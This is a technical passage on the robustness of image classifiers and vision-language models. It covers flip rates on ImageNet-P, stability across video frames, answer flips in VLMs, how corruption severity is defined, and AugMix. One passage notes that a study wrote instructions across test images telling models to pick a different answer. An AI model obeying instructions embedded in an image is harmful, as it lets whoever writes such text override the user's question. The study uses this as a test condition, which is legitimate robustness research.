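Eight of the ten perturbation types use the comparison with the previous frame. On this measure, B flips a third as often as A, although it is right half as often. The measure penalises changes in prediction but hardly penalises a wrong answer that persists. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing frames two steps apart as a harder test, which narrows the gap, with flip rates of 75% for A and 50% for B.

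Like corruption error, the flip rate divides a network's result, here its flip probability, by AlexNet's on the same type. The mean flip rate (mFR) averages the ten flip rates, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Multiplying ResNet-50's published flip rates by AlexNet's flip probabilities recovers how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction:

| Perturbation type | AlexNet's flip probability (%) | ResNet-50's flip rate | ResNet-50's flip probability (%) |
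|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7 | 59 | 14.0 |
| Shot noise | 30.1 | 58 | 17.4 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Zoom blur | 5.9 | 72 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Brightness | 4.9 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Translation | 11.0 | 44 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 13.1 | 52 | 6.8 |
| Tilt | 7.1 | 57 | 4.0 |
| Scaling | 23.5 | 48 | 11.3 |

ResNet-50's predictions changed in about 7.9% of comparisons on average, against 14.0% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0 is therefore not the percentage of comparisons in which its predictions changed.

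### Top-5 distance

A program that shows users its five best guesses should also keep that list steady. The top-5 distance measures how far the list moves between two frames. If $r_i$ is the new rank of the class that previously ranked $i$-th, the distance is

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big|\min(r_i,6)-i\big|.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write the top-5 distance as a double sum, which equals the total number of places the first five classes move. A class that drops out of the top five counts as sixth however far it falls, because a user who sees only five guesses can't tell the difference. In one of their examples, the first two classes swap places, so each moves by one and the distance is 2. In another, the top five reverse order, moving by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places, and the distance is 12. Both cases count as a single flip of the top prediction. If only the fifth and sixth classes swap, the distance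 is 1 and there is no flip.

The mean top-5 distance (mT5D) is $d$ averaged over all comparisons, divided by AlexNet's average, and then averaged over the ten perturbation types. ResNet-50 scores 78.3, so the stability of its top-5 list improved on AlexNet's much less than the stability of its first guess did.

### Results for image classifiers

ResNet-18 changed its top prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time on scaling sequences, or four to five times in 30 comparisons. Larger networks had lower mean flip rates. The rate fell from 52.4 for ResNeXt-50 to 43.2 for ResNeXt-101, and from 56.4 for DenseNet-121 to 46.9 for DenseNet-161.

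Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are distinct. They write that batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values inside a network to keep training steady, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. It lowered mCE from 88.9 to 81.6. The claim about perturbations holds only for the top-5 list, where the mean distance rose from 78.6 to 80.5, because the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once are better evidence for the distinction. Both had a lower mCE than ResNet-50, with no noticeable gain on ImageNet-P.

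Flip rate is much harder to separate from clean accuracy. The 2019 paper's eleven main networks rank in almost the same order by mean flip rate as by clean error. Only two neighbouring pairs swap places, ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 and AlexNet with SqueezeNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a relative mean flip rate, so the benchmark has no measure of stability that adjusts for clean accuracy.

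More training data reduced flips as well as errors. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two networks with the same design. The one trained only on ImageNet had a mean flip rate of 46.1 and a clean accuracy of 79.3%. The other, trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures, had a flip rate of 38.8 and a clean accuracy of 82.2%. The largest Instagram-trained network had a flip rate of 27.8 and a clean accuracy of 85.4%.

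Changing the design or training of ResNet-50 can also make its predictions more stable. A copy of the ImageNet-P leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of software projects, lists 51.2 for a version that slightly blurs its internal feature maps before shrinking them, and 37.4 for one trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation. Adversarial Logit Pairing, the broken defence that cut flips by 41%, also cut top-5 distance by 40% on Tiny ImageNet-P. These reductions alone do not show that the network's predictions became more accurate. The classifier that labels every image a bottle never changes its prediction, so stability should be reported together with accuracy.

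### Neighbouring video frames

ImageNet-P generates its sequences by algorithm, but ordinary video already contains nearly identical images. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one. They kept about 81% of the pairs, discarding those in which the object, background or blur had changed significantly, or in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame.

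Their measure counts a set of frames as correct only if the classifier labels every frame correctly. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score badly, because the measure requires correct answers as well as steady ones. The results on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the smaller of their two datasets, include these:

| Network | Accuracy on the chosen frame (%) | Accuracy on the worst nearby frame (%) | Drop (points) |
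|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 | 53.2 | 15.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3 | 40.8 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, further trained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |

The adversarially trained network had the smallest drop of the five but also the lowest accuracy on the worst frame, so it would be the worst choice for labelling video. Training on video frames raised both accuracies by about 13 points and left the gap between them unchanged. Training on compressed images hardly helped, which makes it less likely that compression damage in the videos caused the errors.

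Shankar and colleagues report a median drop of 16 points on this dataset and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure looks too low, since nearly every ordinary ImageNet-trained network in their detailed results lost at least 13 points on YTBB-Robust.

Much of the drop comes from scoring classifiers on the worst frame in each set. A classifier with an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 neighbouring frames would fail on at least one frame in 18% of sets. An earlier video study by Gu and colleagues used a less strict measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% over the same time span. That study had no human reviewers, so some of its frames may have differed substantially. The lack of review probably matters less than the measure, because without review ResNet-152's drop in the newer study would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6. The worst-frame figure is the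 relevant one for a system that must be right on every frame, such as a car that brakes as soon as it detects an obstacle. The average better describes a system that can combine several frames before acting.

### Vision-language models

Recent studies ask VLMs the same question about slightly altered copies of an image. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, among other changes. Over eight shifts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 6% of the shifted copies, and 17% of images had at least one copy that changed the answer. On a smaller sample, the figures were 8% and 19% for GPT-4o and 7% and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Qwen's changed answers had been spread at random, eight shifts at 6% each would have affected 39% of images rather than 17%, so the changes are concentrated in a minority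 of images.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also less accurate on questions where its answer changed. It answered 78.7% of all questions correctly, and 88% of the 71% whose answers stayed the same under the visual changes. This implies that it was right on only about 56% of the rest, where a guess between two options would give 50%. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the model may be guessing. Stability is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since 12% of the stable answers were wrong.

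Average accuracy can almost completely hide flips in a model's answers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 shifted images. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. These changes affected 4.7% of the answers, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4% because they nearly cancelled out.

Unlike the classifiers of 2019, larger VLMs were not more stable in these tests:

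| Model | Accuracy (%) | Images with at least one changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7 | 39.7 |

The smallest LLaVA model is the most stable in the table but the least accurate. The comparison between model sizes has a flaw, because the last column includes tests in which Wani and colleagues wrote across the picture an instruction to choose a different answer. A model that reads text well may obey such an instruction, which is a different failing from sensitivity to a small shift.

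Stronger models still change their answers when an image changes slightly. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made physics pictures slightly lighter or darker. They report flip rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, although the two models' clean accuracies were close, at 93.2% and 91.8%. The rates were 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures are probably the share of questions whose answer flipped at least once over repeated random changes to the image, because the searches used to build the benchmark found flips at similar rates for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They are therefore not comparable with the 6% to 8% in the earlier tests, which is the share of individual copies that flipped. Some commercial models also give different answers when asked twice about an identical image, which may account for part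 of their flip rate.

Jung and colleagues also tried to prevent flips. They identified directions in a model's internal values that tend to shift when an answer flips, and damped those directions whenever the model was unsure of its next word. For Qwen3-VL-8B under exposure changes, this restored the original answer, correct or not, in 64.5% of flipped cases. But it also changed 12.1% of the answers that had been stable on altered images. If those rates held generally and one altered image in ten caused a flip, the share of answers differing from the original would rise from 10% to about 14%. The method would reduce that share only if more than about 16% of altered images caused flips.

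## What counts as a severe corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich set ImageNet-C's severity levels by choosing five preset settings for each corruption type. Level 3 of fog and level 3 of JPEG compression share a number, but nothing in the design makes them equally damaging. Dividing by AlexNet's errors corrects only for the average difference between types. Other researchers define severity by the loss of visual information, by people's ratings of image quality, or by the accuracy of a reference model or of people. Each definition holds something different constant:

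| Severity defined by | Constant at a given level | Can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| A preset parameter | The setting of the program that alters the image | How much damage the setting does to a particular photograph |
| Loss of visual information | An estimate of how much a viewer could still extract from the image | How hard the object is to recognise |
| People's quality ratings | The average rating of many images | The damage to any one image, and how hard the object is to recognise |
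| Accuracy of a reference model or of people | How often the reference viewer is right | How altered the image looks, and how hard it is for other models |

### Levels set by a parameter

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much preset levels change photographs from COCO. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the clean and corrupted images pixel by pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $e$ is the root-mean-square difference between the images, then in decibels (dB)

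$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20\log_{10} e.$$

A lower PSNR means a larger change. An error of 10% of the pixel range gives 20 dB, and an error of 1% gives 40 dB. Another measure, LPIPS, compares the features a neural network computes from the two images. It is zero for identical images and rises as they differ more.

Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 gave these results:

| Level | ImageNet-C version, PSNR (dB) | ImageNet-C version, LPIPS | Image-quality version, PSNR (dB) | Image-quality version, LPIPS |
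|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.171 | 50.0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 0.316 | 35.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.402 | 27.4 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.462 | 24.2 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.544 | 21.3 | 0.491 |

The second version comes from research on image quality, and its level 1 leaves the photograph unchanged (50 dB stands for identical images). Its levels 3 and 4 are about as strong as levels 1 and 2 of the ImageNet-C version. A model could therefore lose far more accuracy at level 3 of ImageNet-C than at level 3 of the second version simply because the pictures are blurrier.

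Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions within ImageNet-C either. Fog at level 1 changes the pixels more than JPEG compression at level 5 (PSNR of 13.9 dB against 24.4 dB), but LPIPS gives the opposite order (0.206 against 0.416). Neither measure reliably predicts difficulty. The strongest brightness change alters pixels slightly more than the strongest Gaussian noise (PSNR of 9.4 dB against 10.6 dB), yet over the five levels AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of brightened images and 88.6% of noisy ones.

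Becker and colleagues also object that the levels are unevenly spaced, but the unevenness depends partly on the unit. The steps between brightness levels shrink from 5.7 dB to 1.4 dB. As pixel errors, the same five levels are about 8%, 16%, 23%, 29% and 34% of the range, which is much closer to even. For Gaussian noise, the steps in decibels are fairly even, and the pixel errors are 8%, 11%, 16%, 22% and 29%.

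Two corruptions of equal measured strength can still have different sources. Becker and colleagues sort corruptions by the stage at which they arise (the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing, or transmission) and by their visible effect. Blur from an out-of-focus lens varies with an object's distance, blur from movement depends on how long the shutter stays open, and blur from the camera's smoothing software is often the same across the whole picture. A detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail on another, so matching their strength would not make the tests interchangeable.

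They ran the object detector YOLOv10-m on 59 corruptions from three sources and report that the ImageNet-C versions generally hurt its performance more than the image-quality versions at the same level. Faulty code may explain part of the difference. According to their measurements, five of the 24 image-quality corruptions, including impulse noise, left the pictures unchanged at every level. The mildest JPEG compression among the 24 has a PSNR of 4.9 dB, an error of 57% of the pixel range, which is far too large for mild compression. The blur comparison does not have this problem, and it is enough to show that the same level number can mean different severities in different benchmarks.

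### Levels set by ratings or by accuracy

Image-quality researchers choose severity levels by how people judge the pictures. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) takes 25 distortion types and their levels from KADID-10k, a collection of distorted photographs. KADID-10k's creators chose settings meant to lower perceived quality in even steps, then checked them against ratings from 30 crowd workers. Goyal and colleagues averaged the ratings of its 10,125 images by level and found that mean quality fell from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01 at levels 2 to 5.

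Averaged over 25 corruption types, each step is about half a point, so the levels are nearly even. For three of the types, though, the mean rating rose at some step. Goyal and colleagues also added clockwise and anticlockwise rotation, at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 45 degrees. Nobody rated the rotated images, so there is no evidence that the third level, 10 degrees, looks as bad as level 3 of any other corruption.

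Quality ratings also measure how bad a picture looks, which is different from how hard its subject is to recognise. An oversaturated photograph of a dog may look bad even though the dog is easy to recognise.

People often cannot tell the level of a corruption without seeing the original. *DistortBench* has 13,500 questions, each with one distorted picture and four options that pair a distortion with a level. One of the wrong options has the right distortion at the wrong level. Three people with imaging experience answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was correct on 65.7%.

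The best of 18 VLMs, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9% on the full set. That is within the 95% confidence interval for the human majority vote (59.4% to 71.5%), so the model may be as accurate as the people tested, although Goyal and colleagues call low-level perception a major weakness of VLMs. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.4% at level 1 to 72.9% at level 5, which suggests it had the most trouble with faint distortions.

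Setting severity levels by accuracy measures difficulty directly. CCC, a benchmark for models that adapt during testing, calibrates its corruptions by a model's accuracy, and LAION-C includes levels strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The drawback is that the levels depend on which model's accuracy is used to set them.

Mu and Gilmer (2019) show in *MNIST-C* how much a corruption's measured severity can depend on the network used as the reference. They applied 15 corruptions to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tuned the strength of each to raise the error of neural networks while keeping the digits readable. On brightened digits, an ordinary network had 97.3% accuracy, while a network trained to resist adversarial attacks had 10.4%, about the same as random guessing. The same brightness change would therefore count as mild if the first network were the reference and extreme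 if the second were.

### A continuous scale of visual change

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with a continuous scale from an intact image to one with no visual information left. Their metric, visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR), is accuracy averaged over this scale.

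The scale uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's information a viewer could extract from the corrupted version. VIF breaks an image into patterns of different sizes. It models a corruption as weakening these patterns and adding noise to them, and human vision as adding further noise.

A simplified case with a single pattern shows the calculation. Let $S$ be the variance of the pattern's strength across the original image and $N$ the variance of the noise in human vision. If the corruption multiplies the pattern by $g$ and adds noise of variance $Q$, then

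$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\!\big(1+g^2S/(Q+N)\big)}{\log_2\!\big(1+S/N\big)}.$$

With $S=15$ and $N=1$, the denominator is $\log_2 16 = 4$. A corruption that adds noise of variance 4 without changing the pattern's strength makes the numerator $\log_2 4 = 2$, so VIF is 0.5, meaning half the information survives. Doubling the contrast without adding noise makes the numerator $\log_2 61 \approx 5.9$. VIF is then about 1.5, which exceeds 1 because the stronger pattern stands out better from the noise in human vision.

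Shen and colleagues define visual change as

$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}).$$

A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means no information remains. An image that the alteration has improved also gets 0. In one example, a trace of frost on a photograph gives 0.005, and heavier layers give 0.71 and 0.96.

To test a classifier on one corruption type, they draw a photograph and a parameter value at random, corrupt the photograph, and calculate $\Delta_v$ for the result. They repeat this 50,000 times and sort the images into 40 narrow bins by visual change. Within each bin they find the share that the classifier labels correctly. Then they fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ to these shares. The curve starts at the classifier's clean accuracy and can never rise as visual change increases. The score is the area under it:

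$$\hat R_a=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every amount of visual change counts equally. A bin with 2,000 images counts no more than a bin with 200, although its accuracy is better measured. The curve also provides estimates for bins with too few images. Other weights may suit real conditions better. Shen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

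The choice of range can change which classifier scores higher. Suppose classifier A labels 90% of images correctly when $\Delta_v$ is below 0.5 and 30% when it is above, while B labels 70% and 45% correctly. Over the whole range, A scores 60% and B scores 57.5%. On heavily corrupted images alone, B scores 45% and A scores 30%.

Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C misses much of the range. They counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images:

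| Corruption type | Range covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Range covered by the VCR test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

The shares are all multiples of 1/39, so the calculation seems to have used 39 bins. ImageNet-C has five times as many images per type, which makes it easier to reach 20 in a bin, so more images would not fix its gaps. The VCR images have their own gaps for shot and impulse noise, because the strength of these noises grows exponentially with the parameter, and sampling the parameter evenly rarely produces faint noise.

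ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5. By this measure, even its mildest level of noise destroys about half the visual information, so the benchmark barely tests robustness to faint noise. This affected some rankings. A ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized ImageNet had higher accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise than one trained on both Stylized ImageNet and ordinary photographs, but a lower VCR score. Two versions of another network, NoisyMix, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C but different VCR scores.

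### People and networks on the same scale

To compare networks with people, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They used 14 corruption types: nine from ImageNet-C (including Gaussian blur, one of its development types), uniform noise, two more blurs and two colour changes. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 everyday categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals, or roughly 16 answers per person. The networks chose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers mapped to the same 16 categories.

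Two ratios compare a network's curve with the human one. Let $A^h$ and $A^m$ be the areas under the human and model curves, $A^{h>m}$ the area where the human curve lies above the model's, and $A^{m>h}$ the area where the model's lies above. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}.$$

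Suppose people score 90% on the lighter half of the range and 60% on the heavier half, while a network scores 80% and 70%. Both average 75%, but HMRI is $1-5/75\approx 0.93$ because people are more accurate on light corruption, and MRSI is $5/75\approx 0.07$ because the network is more accurate on heavy corruption. An HMRI of 1 would mean the network is at least as accurate as people at every point in the range.

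None of the roughly 20 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on Gaussian or uniform noise. The three best on Gaussian noise, which included the largest DINOv2, were more accurate than people only when visual change exceeded 0.85. The gap was widest for blur. The published ratios for an ordinary ResNet-50 also make it possible to work out people's average accuracy:

| Corruption type | People (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 after further training on corrupted images (%) |
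|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53 | 69 |
| Glass blur | 82 | 47 | 65 |
| Frost | 81 | 43 | 58 |

The further training, on about 12,000 images, closed around half of the gap for the two blurs and over a third for frost. Shen and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that ImageNet-C understates the gap between people and networks. The improvement is weak evidence, since training on a corruption usually raises accuracy on that corruption whichever levels a benchmark uses. The human and model curves are better evidence because they show the gap directly over the whole range.

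Networks did better on consistency, the share of corrupted images that get the same answer as their originals. The three best networks matched or beat people at every level of Gaussian noise, and every network beat people when the visual change was small. But the comparison favours the networks, because a network always gives the same answer to the same image and so its curve starts at 100%. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so human consistency had to be measured by comparing answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clean image.

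The human results also test whether equal visual change means equal difficulty for people. If it did, their accuracy would fall along the same curve for every corruption type. The curves were statistically indistinguishable among four kinds of noise and among five kinds of blur, but motion blur, brightness, frost and the colour changes each had their own curve. A visual change of 0.7 is therefore about as difficult for people with Gaussian noise as with uniform noise, but the difficulty differs between noise and frost.

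Even two types of noise at the same point on the scale can differ in difficulty for networks. Beyond a visual change of 0.8, networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

The method does not cover geometric changes such as translation, rotation and elastic transformation, because VIF compares each part of the altered image with the same place in the original. Moving a photograph 30 pixels to the left can put sky where the original has roof. The VIF score would then fall as if the roof had been destroyed, although a viewer could still see it clearly. VIF suits changes that weaken the image or add noise locally.

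Measures based on neural networks, such as LPIPS, may handle a wider range of changes, but Shen and colleagues preferred VIF because that range can depend unpredictably on the images used to train the measure.

### Whether a higher level is harder

A stronger setting can make an object easier to see. Shen and colleagues give the example of brightening, which hides objects in a bright image and may reveal them in a dark one. Suppose a corruption doubles every pixel value and caps the results at 1. In a sunlit photograph, a white van at 0.9 against a wall at 0.6 disappears, because both become 1. In a night photograph, a figure at 0.10 against a background at 0.05 becomes 0.20 against 0.10, which doubles the difference between them.

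Even averaged over many images, some levels are out of order. The measurements by Becker and colleagues include these:

| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic transformation | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | LPIPS | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Gamma correction fault | PSNR (dB) | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |

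Elastic transformation is strongest at level 2, and its level 5 is slightly weaker than its level 1. Becker and colleagues explain that some lower levels shift larger parts of the picture than higher ones do. Saturation is weakest at level 3. Gamma correction, one of a set of simulated camera failures, alters the brightness of mid-tones. Its effect nearly vanishes at level 2, probably because the setting there is close to its normal value, between too low and too high.

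If accuracy dips at level 2 and recovers at level 3, the cause may be how much the images change at each level rather than the model. Plotting accuracy against measured change would help with saturation and gamma, but less with elastic transformation, because pixel-by-pixel measures of that corruption mostly reflect displacement.

VCR avoids misordered settings by sorting images according to visual change, but the accuracy curve it fits can never rise as visual change grows. If a network did better on moderately blurred images than on slightly blurred ones, perhaps because it had trained on moderate blur, the curve would smooth out the difference, but the unsmoothed accuracy in each bin would show it.

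### Whether the label survives

Corruption benchmarks count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the clean photograph's label, even when the corruption has hidden the object. If 30% of level-5 images no longer showed their object, but all images at levels 1 to 4 did, a classifier that was right whenever the object was visible and wrong otherwise would score 70% at level 5 and 94% over all five levels, though none of its errors would reflect a lack of robustness.

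The VCR scale extends to images with no information left, so no viewer can score 100%. Comparing models with people partly solves this problem, because people face the same unreadable images.

Mu and Gilmer tried to prevent the problem when they built MNIST-C. They began with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that lowered networks' accuracy, left the digit recognisable, could plausibly occur in practice and did not duplicate one another. They judged by eye whether a digit was still recognisable. They report that most of an ordinary network's errors were on images a person could easily read, which implies that some were not. They did not measure human accuracy, so the share of unreadable digits is unknown.

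Their training experiments give better evidence that the labels survive:

| Corruption | Network trained on clean digits (%) | After training on the other 30 corruptions (%) | After training on this corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 99.3 |
| Edges only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 99.1 |
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 99.1 |
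| Mean of all 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 99.1 |

A network trained on a corruption could identify almost every corrupted digit, so the information must still be in the images. The ordinary network's errors came mostly from unfamiliarity with the corruption. The experiment cannot show that people could read the same digits, since a network may detect traces that people miss.

A similar argument gives a rough upper limit on the share of ImageNet-C images that have lost their label completely. The error of DINOv3, the strongest model in the earlier comparison, rises by only about four percentage points from clean to corrupted images. If the whole rise came from level 5, its error there would be about 20 points higher than on clean images. So, averaged over the 15 types, no more than roughly a fifth of level-5 images can have lost their label completely, and the true share is probably smaller. This assumes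 that the model recognises the object itself, but it might sometimes guess correctly from the background or have seen the original photograph during training.

Whether a corrupted image can still be labelled correctly also depends on who is labelling it and how specific the label must be. In Shen and colleagues' study, people's accuracy on noisy images fell quickly once visual change passed about 0.8, while the best networks still recognised some objects that people missed. But participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and might have recognised more with longer. They also chose among 16 broad categories, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. A dog in thick fog may be recognisable as a dog when its breed is not, so high human accuracy on broad categories does not show that people could still assign ImageNet's finer labels.

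Elastic transformation can make an object detection label wrong while the object stays visible, because it moves parts of the picture without moving the boxes around the objects. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector can then lose points for drawing its box around the object's new position. Moving the boxes with the picture would remove this error, but their benchmark does not do so.

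## Whether the corruptions are new to the model

The networks in the *MNIST-C* experiments reached about 99% accuracy on a corruption after training on it, so a high score on a corruption benchmark can come from training on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C to measure how well networks handle corruptions that are new to them. They write that progress on it should indicate general robustness, because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. This argument holds only if the 15 corruption types are new to the model and varied enough to represent corruptions outside the benchmark.

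### The 2019 training rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a rule that lets researchers train on ImageNet and any other images. They can use standard augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions, such as uniform noise. The rule discourages training on the 15 test corruptions, and researchers who do so must declare it. Fitting a network to the test corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. The standard is based on people, who cope with a new Instagram filter without practice.

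The rule has two gaps. It excludes corruptions by name, so it permits training on uniform noise even though the test contains Gaussian noise, and Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy falls in the same way under both. It also doesn't limit what the other image collections contain, so training a network on a billion photographs from the web complies with the rule even if many of them are blurred or foggy.

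### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed AugMix, the augmentation method with the low flip rate on ImageNet-P, to keep the test corruptions out of training. They began with a standard list of image operations and removed those that overlap with ImageNet-C, including changes in contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness. They also used no noise or blur. The nine remaining operations include rotation, sideways shifts, posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarizing (inverting pixels above a certain brightness).

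For each training photograph $x$, AugMix builds three chains of operations. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations in a row, at random strengths. AugMix then averages the three results using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1, and blends that average with the original photograph:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

The proportion $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.46. If $m$ is 0.4, the final value is $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.46\approx0.60$. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrealistic, but averaging the results of several short chains with the original gives varied pictures that still resemble the photograph.

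AugMix also trains the network to give similar answers for different versions of a photograph. It makes two altered versions and compares the network's class probabilities for the original, $p_0$, with those for the altered versions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $M$ is the average of the three, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

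The divergence is zero when all three sets of probabilities agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.9 on the original photograph and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered versions. The average probability is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is their mean, 0.137. Training minimises the usual classification error on the original photograph plus a multiple of this divergence.

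Each part of the method lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C. A Wide ResNet network had an error of 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% when it trained on single random chains, 13.1% with blended chains, and 11.2% with the divergence added as well. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%.

AugMix lowered the corruption error on all 15 corruption types, none of which was on its list of operations. The largest drops were on contrast, from 79 to 58, and motion blur, from 84 to 66. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as robustness to unseen corruptions. But AugMix can produce something very close to motion blur without using a blur operation.

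### Similarity between augmentations and test corruptions

AugMix often blends shifted copies of a picture, which can reproduce the blur from a moving camera. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, averaging it with copies shifted right by one and two pixels gives 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. A camera moving three pixels during the exposure would record the same values.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by training networks with one basic operation each, overlaying randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. Under motion blur, networks trained with geometric operations did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

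To measure such similarities, they represented each image operation by its average effect on a neural network. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of values in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network when it processes image $x$. An operation $t$ then has the features

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two operations are similar if their features are close, even if they work in different ways. The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) compares a whole augmentation method with a corruption $c$. It takes a large random sample $A$ of the alterations the method produces and finds the one closest to the corruption's average features:

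$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

MSD uses the closest alteration because it predicts error better than the average does: a small share of similar training images is enough to keep error low. Suppose that, on a scale with a single feature, impulse noise lies at 0 and motion blur at 10. A method that uses impulse noise for 10% of its training images and motion blur for the rest has an average of 9, which is far from impulse noise, but its MSD from impulse noise is 0. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, and error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero.

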